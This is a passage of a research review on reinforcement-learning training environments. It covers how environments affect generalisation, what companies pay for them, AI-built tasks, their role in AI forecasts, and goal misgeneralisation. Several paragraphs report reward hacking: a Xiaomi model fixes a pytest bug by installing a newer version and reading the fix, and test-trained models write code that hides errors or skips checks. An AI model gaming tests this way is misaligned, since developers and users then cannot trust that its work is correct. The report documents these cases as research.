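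The baselines also differed between studies. Zhu and colleagues found that training on more environments can be worse, but mainly in comparison with training on a better selection of them. Training on all 170 environments still beat no training in three of the four columns. Liu and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting point, which is a stricter test than Sancaktar and colleagues' comparison of two trained models.

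Together, the experiments support adding environments as long as the model can sometimes succeed in them and they don't interfere too much with each other, but not using the number of environments as a measure of richness. In most of the experiments, computing power also matters, since a larger computing budget would let a model practise more in each environment and make more attempts at hard tasks.

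### What small models can show about large ones

GRPO needs a mix of scores at any model size. But a particular choice of tasks is unlikely to suit a much larger model, because many of them would be too easy for it.

Larger models may also make better use of the same environments. In *EnvScaler*, reinforcement learning without prior imitation raised scores on one set of tool-use tests by 2.4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 4.0 points with 4 billion and 8.7 points with 8 billion. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on all 170 environments lowered the multi-step score of the 4-billion model but slightly raised that of the 8-billion model. Interference between environments might therefore shrink as models grow, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

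The benefit of varied harnesses held over a wider range. Training with 18 harnesses instead of one raised the average score on new combinations by 9.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for the 30-billion-parameter model. With a different learning algorithm, however, the larger model gained more than the smaller one, 4.9 points against 3.6. Variety seems likely to help still larger models, but the size of the gain can't be predicted from these results.

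Rankings of individual environments are much less likely to carry over to larger models. Training on BabyAI improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance in WebShop but worsened that of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so there is little reason to expect training on Sokoban or SciWorld to have the same effect on a model a hundred times larger.

Most of the experiments also measure the effect of a small model's first few environments, while AI companies add environments to models that have already trained in many. Another online shop might teach such a model almost nothing, but it might also do less damage to the model's other skills, because the model would keep practising them at the same time. Companies could test this by removing groups of environments from a large training run, but *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* notes that the principles behind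 the best agents' training environments remain largely undisclosed.

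## What AI companies spend on environments and on compute

The largest AI companies publish little about their training environments, but sellers and some buyers have described the market. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 new companies supplying environments. Barber and Denain's 18 respondents included sellers and buyers. Sellers have an interest in making environments sound important, but a researcher at one of the smaller labs confirmed the prices they gave.

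### What companies buy

Coding environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups for their private code. To show how code becomes training tasks, they describe the public project SWE-rebench. It started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and kept those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the fix and every test that had failed passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original number.

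Companies also buy copies of websites and office software. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. In a copy of Excel, a model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Quality varies widely. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use AI to hastily build buggy websites that are useless for training.

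For specialised work, companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contractors. These experts design tasks and write reference solutions, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a language model uses to score each attempt.

### What buyers look for

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. This fits how GRPO works, because a group of attempts that all fail gives it no learning signal. One person would drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%, but would include some tasks that the model always fails, because it may become able to learn from them later. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible, though, so the seller may need to have an expert solve it without seeing the answer.

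One founder said that reward hacking, the chief worry, takes many rounds of revision to prevent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model that was asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest and instead installed a newer version and read the fix there. Xiaomi's developers removed leftover files that revealed solutions, cut off network access, and had an AI agent look for other ways to cheat. They repeated these steps until the agent found none. In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

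This checking limits how fast suppliers can grow. They told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One founder said revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, released in July 2026, combines about 365,000 tasks from 23 existing collections. The company screened some of the collections for faulty tasks by checking that the reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. This screening cut one collection from 32,079 tasks to 6,275 and another from 4,703 to 2,232, but a third lost only 56 of its 4,578. These checks can't detect a test that rejects correct work, for example because it requires the exact wording of an error message.

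### The cost of one more task

Most of the tasks that Barber and Denain heard about cost between $200 and $2,000, with a few complex programming tasks at $20,000. For the cost of computing, they cite Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments. They multiplied the length of an attempt, measured in tokens (fragments of words), by the price of computing, the number of attempts and the number of times a company uses the task:

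500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400

The environment's share of the total cost then depends on the price of the task. The last column shows the share if attempts are only 100,000 tokens long, which Erdil and colleagues said was typical in August 2025. The half-million figure was their forecast for a year later.

| Price of task | Share if computing costs $2,400 | Share if computing costs $480 |
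| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 8% | 29% |
| $2,000 | 45% | 81% |
| $20,000 | 89% | 98% |

The share of 8% to 45% is a rough estimate for long tasks. The $15 is the price customers paid to use the model Grok 4, so it measures the sales a company gives up by using its chips for training, which may be well above the cost of running them. The number of attempts per task also varies, and Xiaomi's 16 would reduce the $2,400 to $600. On the environment side, the table leaves out the cost of software copies. A $300,000 copy of Slack that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each.

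In one recent case, computing cost far less than the tasks probably did. According to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*, the company and NVIDIA made 2,500 office tasks and trained a model on them for about 11 hours on 128 chips, raising its score on an office automation test from 34.0% to 57.7%. The training used a little over half an hour of one chip's time per task, or about $3 if a chip costs $5 an hour. This leaves out any earlier experiments, but even a task that cost $200 to make would have cost many times more than the computing.

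Erdil and colleagues argue that companies should pay more for tasks because bad ones waste computing power. If only half of all $200 tasks are useful, each useful one costs $5,200 including computing, while a $2,000 task that is certain to be useful costs $4,400. The $200 tasks cost less per useful task only if at least 59% of them are useful.

The argument is weaker if the company can spot useless tasks early. If it drops them after the first of the five uses, it loses only $680 on each, and the cheap tasks are better value if more than 27% of them are useful. This assumes a useful cheap task teaches as much as an expensive one, which Erdil and colleagues would dispute. Tasks that reward cheating are also harder to spot, because the model appears to be succeeding.

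### Comparing whole budgets

Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. They compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The first figure is about a nineteenth of the second, but Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, so environments probably take a larger share of its budget than this ratio suggests.

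The $19 billion covers more than reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's reinforcement learning budget at just over 10% of the cost of pretraining. Environments could therefore be a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning even if they are a small part of all research spending. Figures for purchases also leave out what companies make themselves or already own. OpenAI is building its own team to produce training data, and Google already owns Google Docs, so it doesn't need to buy a copy.

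Good environments may be scarce even if they take up a small share of the budget. An addition can be cheap even though computing power can't replace it, as with the glass doors missing from the delivery robot's simulated building. A company may also spend little because suppliers can't make more tasks of the quality it wants.

To decide which input is scarce, a company would have to know how much it would gain from spending another dollar on each. He et al. come closest to measuring this. Their ranking of environments above tasks and attempts held in all 21 settings they tried, including web search and two other model families. But they counted environments without pricing them. If doubling the number of environments costs ten times as much as doubling the attempts, attempts could still be the better buy.

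### How many environments developers report

*AgentMercury* (2026) describes a system that generates imaginary companies, each with its own records and software, for agents to investigate. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a similar system for everyday services such as spa bookings.

| Source | Environments | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | 1,827 generated, plus real search and coding tools | 85,267 |
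| *General Agent*, May 2026 | 1,040 subject areas | 4,504 |
| *Scaling Agentic RL*, July 2026 | 23 collections | about 365,000 |
| *AgentMercury*, August 2026 | 4,326 | 43,300 |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | thousands for office work alone | no total |

These numbers are hard to compare because companies use the word "environment" loosely. Prime Intellect calls all 365,000 tasks environments in the title of its July release. DeepSeek also reports how many sandboxes, or isolated copies of an environment, it runs at once. The number rose from hundreds of thousands in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to millions in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). But a thousand sandboxes may all hold the same task, so the count is closer to a measure of computing power than of variety.

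In the training run that *AgentMercury* describes, the agent saw only 3,200 of the 43,300 tasks, or 7.4%. The number of tasks did not limit that run, since the developers could have trained for 13 times as long without repeating one.

DeepSeek tested whether the kind of task matters. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, only about 5% of the tasks were general tasks in its generated environments. A model trained on these alone improved substantially on three tests of using unfamiliar software tools. A model trained only on search and coding tasks did not, although DeepSeek had many more of them. The models came from separate training runs, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. Still, the result fits the experiments on smaller models, in which a larger collection was often worse than a well-chosen one.

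*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* goes further and credits better data and environments with essentially all of the gains from post-training. DeepSeek used no new learning algorithms at this stage, so this is a reason to rank environments above algorithms. But the model's scores also kept rising with longer training, so the finding doesn't justify ranking environments above computing power.

### Environments built by AI

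AI now does much of the work of building environments. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent collected data, wrote tools for using it, and made up tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check. One task was to plan a three-day trip that met a long list of conditions on hotels, restaurants and prices. The agent started with a simple task and gradually made it harder. DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

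By September 2026, DeepSeek was training its model to make tasks and rewarding it when they were difficult and correct. For coding, one agent designs a task and another sets it up. Several others attempt it, an inspector looks for mistakes and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the model's ability to build tasks "far from perfect". People still supply much of the raw material, including public code, records of employees' work with the model, and their complaints about its failures.

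Prime Intellect ran over 1,000 agents for several days with hardly any supervision to make its 4,504 tasks. The agents adjusted the difficulty to suit a fairly weak model, GPT-5-mini, which solved 25% of the hardest group. GLM-5.1, which wrote the tasks, solved 79% of that group, so it had little left to learn from those tasks.

AI can make harder tasks too. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly adds requirements to existing environments. On one set of tasks, it cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 87% to 29%. Three other models improved after training on recorded attempts at such tasks, so at least some of the tasks were useful, though some of the drop could come from tasks that no longer work.

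A cheaper method is to combine parts that already work. *CompoWorld* (2026) builds environments from sets of reusable services. With 20 services, there are 1,140 ways to choose three. A fault in one service would affect 171 of these combinations, so *CompoWorld* reasonably treats service quality as central to further growth.

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI companies would move away from generated tasks and toward ones that experts spend months on. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have instead invested heavily in generating tasks automatically, which counts against the prediction. Companies that disclose less may have made the predicted shift.

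### Why mathematics and code improved first

AI has improved fastest at work that is quick to check. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved 10 of 12 problems from the world finals of a university programming contest. A simple explanation is that a company can score millions of attempts during reinforcement learning if a program checks each answer in seconds, but not if an expert has to spend an hour on each one.

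There are at least three other explanations. Programmers have published a great deal of code, along with records of how they fixed it, so models already know a good deal about programming when reinforcement learning begins. Companies have also invested more in programming, which made up 68% of the tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, compared with 12% for general use of tools. Finally, progress is more visible where work is easy to check, whereas it would take years to find out if AI were getting much better at advising managers.

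Investment is hard to separate from ease of checking because labs invest partly according to how easily work can be checked. A supplier told Barber and Denain that labs focus on work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and therefore expected demand for office tasks to grow enormously. Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking, although they are as easy to check as ever, because what models learn from them carries over less well to other work, according to another supplier.

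The cost of checking an agent's work doesn't alone determine whether agents make progress. Agents have found NetHack and Craftax very hard, even though both games keep score automatically, which is cheap. They have made progress on OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers work such as making slides and preparing tax returns, even though having experts judge the results is expensive. Kourabi and Patel consider the GDPval tasks unusually specific, but report that by January 2026 the experts rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a human professional's about 71% of the time.

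The best evidence that checking itself matters comes from comparisons within programming, where the amount of published code and the level of investment are the same. Xiaomi trained one set of models only to pass tests. The models increasingly wrote code that hid errors or skipped checks, which helped to pass the tests but made the programs harder to maintain, a quality the tests didn't measure. When a second model also compared the passing solutions and gave more credit to the better ones, the trained models made smaller and cleaner changes.

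AI companies can also check a growing range of work cheaply. For tasks without a clear right answer, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model itself as the grader, with rubrics and only a small number of human judgements. Xiaomi's graders compare several website designs side by side. However, a model that grades its own work may overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

### Computing power and environments grew together

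OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, according to Kourabi and Patel. If so, about 18 months of progress came from later training. Kourabi and Patel credit most of that progress to greater computing power, while DeepSeek credits data and environments for its progress. The two companies may have had different bottlenecks. But OpenAI was also buying large numbers of environments during those months, so its progress can't show whether computing power or environments mattered more.

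Comparing companies doesn't show whether agents gain more from extra computing power or extra environments, because the companies with the most computing power can usually also afford the most environments. Companies also buy environments for the kinds of work where they expect training to succeed. A company could measure the two effects separately by training copies of one large model, giving some twice the computing power with the same environments and others twice the environments with the same computing power. A study by He and colleagues did something similar, but only with small models.

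## What environment limits imply for AI forecasts

Forecasters usually start with computing power because it is easy to estimate from chip counts, prices and budgets. Nobody has a reliable unit for measuring environments, so most forecasts assume that suitable ones will exist by the time companies can afford the computation to train in them.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations training such a system would take with 2020 algorithms. She based the estimate on six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a probability of being about right.

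| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation up to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of a brain, trained on tasks of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Tasks of a year or more, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
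| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of a brain, tasks of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network on the scale of a brain, tasks of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution estimate is too low. Cotra gave this figure assuming that researchers have the data and environments they need, so it doesn't include the risk that they lack them.

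For the three anchors with a horizon in their name, Cotra used the formula

training computation = F · H · K · P^α

where F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, H is the length of a task in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K · P^α is the number of examples the network needs, with K and α estimated from existing networks.

One of Cotra's examples is a network that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a one-hour task and a network with about 3 billion parameters and 100 billion operations per second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the network needs about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10^25 operations, which Cotra estimated would cost $200 million.

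Those examples add up to more than seven million years of play. The formula accounts for running the network but not for supplying the games. A network can practise learning unfamiliar games only if someone keeps supplying new ones. If it needed even one new game per million examples, it would need 65,000 games.

### Task horizon

Cotra's *task horizon*, the H in the formula, is roughly how long a network has to act before we can tell whether it performs better than a slightly different one. It might be seconds for answering a customer's question and years for running a company. A horizon ten times as long means training takes ten times as much compute. Cotra called the task horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

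She thought the horizon might be long because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. But good feedback can shorten the horizon. Children do homework and brush their teeth for immediate approval from adults, who know that these habits have later benefits. Developers can also break long tasks into short steps. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a model that learns to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay and can then write a whole essay by repeating this.

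Most training mixes tasks with different horizons, and Cotra showed how much the mixture matters. Suppose there are ten task lengths, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. If 80% of the examples can use the shortest length, 80% of the remainder the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

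The supply of environments therefore affects Cotra's estimate even though the formula has no term for it. If developers can build short tasks that teach skills useful in long ones, the estimate falls towards 10^31 operations. If only year-long projects teach those skills, the estimate rises to 10^38, and someone also has to build environments in which an agent can work for a simulated year and get a meaningful score. One of Cotra's suggestions was to have a population of agents compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds.

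### The evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor is a rough upper limit based on the one process known to have produced general intelligence. She assumed about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most with nervous systems like a tiny worm's, each performing perhaps 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10^25 operations per second in total, or 10^41 over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons.

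The evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' brains but not what it would take to simulate the world around them. Dividing the Earth's surface into squares of 10 by 10 metres and simulating each with 10^12 operations per second, about what a graphics card can do, would add only 50% to the total. Using that much computation for each worm's surroundings would multiply the total by about 100 million. Nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be, so the anchor is an upper limit only if a fairly coarse simulation is enough.

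There are also reasons to expect that less computation would be needed. Cotra pointed out that natural populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Designers could test more directly for the abilities they want. Critics of the evolution anchor reply that Earth's history may have been unusually lucky, the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

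### How a shortage would change the dates

Cotra's forecast, as Karnofsky summarises it, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Karnofsky noted that these dates depend on computing power being the bottleneck, and that it might prove "prohibitively difficult" to give an AI enough tries at the key tasks. On the blog Cold Takes, he wrote that transformative AI could take a very long time for lack of training data and environments.

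Suppose, for illustration, there is an 80% chance that the necessary environments will exist by 2055, independent of progress in computing. The chance of transformative AI by 2055 would then fall from 50% to 40%.

The two are unlikely to be independent, though. Defenders of the forecast argued that a company spending billions of dollars on computing for one training run could easily pay thousands of people to build environments. Critics replied that companies can buy only what people know how to make. In 2020, nobody could say which environments would teach general reasoning, or even how to measure it well. The defenders' argument has held up better for programming, where companies now know fairly well which environments to buy, than for work like management.

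### How well computing power can replace environments

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. At an elasticity of zero, extra computing power is useless without extra environments. The higher the elasticity, the more extra computing power can do by itself. A standard formula with equal weights for computing power C and environments E is

output = (½ · C^r + ½ · E^r)^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

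where s is the elasticity. At s = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C · E. Output here means the value of the training, and all three quantities start at 1. The following table is an illustration, not a measurement:

| Elasticity | Computing ×10, environments fixed | Computing ×100, environments fixed | Computing ×10, environments ×3 | Both ×10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 4.6 | 10 |
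| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 6.0 | 10 |

If environments stay fixed, more computing power can at most double output at an elasticity of 0.5, but can raise it without limit at an elasticity of 1 or above. The elasticity matters much less if environments grow too, even if they grow more slowly than computing power.

When both inputs grow tenfold, output grows tenfold whatever the elasticity. AI companies have been buying more of both, and as long as they continue, a forecaster can extrapolate their progress without knowing the elasticity. If environments fall behind, the forecast could be badly wrong.

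Small experiments don't settle whether larger networks or more computing power can make up for a shortage of training environments. A deeper network didn't help when there were only 100 CoinRun levels, which suggests that network size is a poor substitute for more levels. Extra computing power did help in Kinetix, but the supply of levels there was unlimited, so that result doesn't show whether computing power can make up for a shortage. Nobody has published an estimate of this tradeoff for large language models.

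### The case for a leap

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict a sudden improvement once companies train models in thousands of diverse environments, which they expect will let the models adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model on general text and then adjusted it separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning in 2025 was still at the earlier stage, with models trained in a few narrow environments and performing poorly outside them.

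Barnett and colleagues measure the training needed by how long people would take to do the same tasks. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of continuous human work. Reinforcement learning with 1,000 times as much computation, comparable to what leading companies spent on pretraining, would need tasks that would take people about 6,000 years. They round this to 10,000 because the estimate is so uncertain. Developing the video game GTA V took a similar amount of human work.

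The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per task. If a model made ten times as many attempts at each task, 600 years of tasks would use just as much computing power, though repeated attempts probably teach less than new tasks do.

To get enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification and a grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. The internet has plenty of software to copy, and rebuilding large programs would give models practice at the equivalent of weeks of careful work. But thorough tests are hard to write, and programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would teach high-level management or planning outside software, so the leap they predict would not automate all work.

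They also have a commercial interest in the prediction, because they sell environments at Mechanize. Developers now report using thousands of environments, as they predicted, but published collections are still far short of 10,000 years of work. Even if each of the 365,000 tasks that Prime Intellect released took a person eight hours, the collection would total only about 330 years. The prediction has therefore not had a full public test.

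### The case for a continued trend

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. By August, progress had sped up, but without very large jumps.

Greenblatt's evidence comes from the research organisation METR, which estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. This length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in the first part of 2025. Annual growth therefore rose from about 3.3-fold to 3.9-fold and then 6.5-fold.

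In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt disputes the claim that companies have used poor training environments and that good ones will produce a leap in AI progress. On this view, a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better environments probably produced a substantial part of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are needed just to keep the trend going. Even if companies previously neglected environments, the people they now assign to them would otherwise have worked on something nearly as useful.

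Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and possibly language model pretraining. A breakthrough in making training environments could be another, but a rate of about one per decade gives little reason to expect it in any particular year.

This is a good argument against treating every new source of environments as a leap. It is less convincing if environments have a threshold effect, as Barnett and colleagues believe, because past trends would then not show what happens beyond the threshold. They expect reinforcement learning to repeat what happened with pretraining, which is the second of Greenblatt's possible exceptions.

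### AI that builds its own environments

Some forecasters expect faster progress because AI can build environments for training its successors. A company can find a valuable skill that its model lacks, build environments that teach that skill, and include them in the next training run. As models get better at programming, they can do more of this work, and each new model may build better environments than the last.

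Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before. Suppose the environments built by each model produce *g* times the gain of those built by its predecessor. If *g* stays at 0.5, the total gain is twice that of the first round. If it stays at 0.8, the total is five times the first. The total grows without limit only if *g* is at least 1. Nobody has published a measurement of *g*, and it could change as the easiest improvements run out.

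In 2025, Greenblatt expected the effect to grow gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. In the Redwood Research essay, he guessed that models were about three years away from building good environments largely on their own. Part of this has happened sooner, as agents at DeepSeek and Prime Intellect already build tasks.

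*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that now that environments can be generated in bulk, the main limit is what each one contains rather than how many exist. For agents that use computers, the paper emphasises how much behaviour an environment supports and whether it includes the kind of interaction the agent fails at. An AI can find such failures in test results, but it can't learn how an unfamiliar hospital works without information from that hospital.

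Sceptics also argue that if companies have to build environments for every skill, their models still lack people's ability to learn a new job from a little experience. Covering the economy one skill at a time would, they say, be slow and expensive. Supporters answer that models already improve somewhat at things they haven't trained on, and that a company could automate a great deal of work even with inefficient learners. The two sides disagree about how much practice in one kind of work helps with another, and whether it helps more as models train on more varied tasks.

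### Looking back at 2020

Ngo expected in 2020 that environments would become important, and they have. Even so, AI progress has so far been much faster than the compute-based forecasts of the time predicted.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of Cotra's error to algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Combined with growth in computing power, this raised effective computation 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. With updated figures, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030 for AGI.

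Environments may still have been important. Analysts often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to reach the same performance, and better training data and environments can also reduce the computation needed. Some of the progress that Cotra missed may therefore have come from environments, which she assumed would be available.

Astral Codex Ten also concludes that the short-horizon anchor was too low, because AI can now do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's horizon concerns the tasks it has to train on. A model could learn from short tasks and then succeed at long ones, so current models' success at hour-long tasks doesn't show that they needed hour-long examples in training.

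### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly changed its forecast dates in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 because coding had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective computation it would take to automate programming, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

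In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

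None of the listed forecasting methods treats environments as a separate input. They extrapolate measures such as AI's research judgement, its effect on employees' productivity and the share of research tasks it can do. Environments affect these forecasts only through their contribution to past progress. This is reasonable as long as the supply of environments keeps up, and AI systems that speed up other research might also speed up the building of environments.

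A shortage of environments would probably affect the forecast for automated AI research less than the forecast for automating all office work. AI companies already have excellent material for training AI systems to do AI research, including their own code and experiments, many of which give a measurable result within hours or days. They have much less for legal strategy or running a business, where a decision may take years to show its effects. A shortage could therefore leave a longer gap between the two than the forecasts imply, unless AI researchers find ways for agents to learn from far less experience.

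### What would settle the disagreement

Barnett and colleagues' prediction would gain support if a model trained on thousands of years' worth of varied tasks suddenly got much better at kinds of work it wasn't trained on. High scores on more software tasks would not be enough, since they might only reflect practice on similar tasks.

Steady progress while companies greatly improve their environments would be strong evidence for Greenblatt's view. The METR figures for 2024 and 2025 fit this pattern only roughly, because progress sped up, though without an obvious jump. The acceleration at Anthropic departs further from the old trend, but METR attributes most of it to AI in general, so it is weak evidence against his narrower claim about environments.

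If AI-built environments are driving a feedback loop, each generation of models should build environments with less human checking, and the gains from training on them should not shrink from one generation to the next. A rise in the number of AI-built environments would be weak evidence of such a loop, because many could be faulty or redundant.

A shortage of training environments would leave companies with more computing power than they could use productively. Longer training on their existing environments would bring hardly any improvement, and they would offer more and more money for new tasks. Progress would slow first in work that is hard to simulate or score, while mathematics and programming continued to improve. Companies also invest less in those kinds of work, which could explain the uneven progress, but if it persisted after they had spent heavily on them, it would be hard to explain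 without a shortage.

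## Which goals a training environment can tell apart

Suppose a simulated mouse trains in thousands of different mazes and gets a reward when it reaches the cheese, which is always in the same corner. A policy that looks for cheese and a policy that heads for the corner take the same routes and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. The two policies behave differently only when the cheese is somewhere else.

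Reaching the corner is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training as the intended one. If the mouse later runs skilfully past the cheese to an empty corner, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the grader is perfect, because the agent scores badly only after training, when the score no longer changes its behaviour.

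Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they moved the cheese to random places, the trained mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Larger regions gave better results, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide to where the cheese was.

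Langosco and colleagues say that a policy has a goal if pursuit of some reward function explains its behaviour better than a fixed routine does, so nobody has to assume that the mouse wants anything. In a small grid, their test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the cheese's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires the true reward to be low, but it doesn't specify how low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

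### Goals that no behaviour can separate

The same ambiguity arises when someone watches an expert and tries to work out what reward the expert is maximising, a problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square, x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so. The agent would behave the same way in this maze in either case, so watching it for longer won't show which explanation is right.

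Moving the walls can help show which squares are rewarding. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y. Then y must be rewarding. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 20% less, y must also be worth more than 0.8^7, or about 21%, of what x is worth. A few more mazes with different distances would further narrow the range of possible values for y relative to x.

Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to every square doesn't change the best way to act in any maze, so no maze can reveal these differences between reward functions. Amin and Singh argue that we can ignore such differences. They proved that an experimenter who can build any environment from a given set of states can work out everything else about the reward function with an error of at most ε. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

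Their method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. In each remaining state, the agent can then either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the agent switches from gambling to staying when α reaches 0.3, the state's value is 70% of the way from worst to best. Each environment can test all the states at once, so measuring the values of 100 states with an error of 0.01 takes only about 21 environments.

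Real experimenters can't send an agent wherever they like. In one simulation, Amin and Singh could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimates from a single maze were still wrong by more than 5 on some square. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible effectively reduced this error. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to generalise to new ones.

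Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general account of when the ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, g(R) the thing we want to compute from it, and R* the true reward function. Even infinite data can show only that R is one of the functions with f(R) = f(R*). That is enough if

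f(R) = f(R*) implies g(R) = g(R*)

If the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, we can't tell from the data whether the reward is for reaching the cheese or for reaching the corner. This ambiguity is harmless if we only need a good policy for those same mazes, but not if we need one for mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

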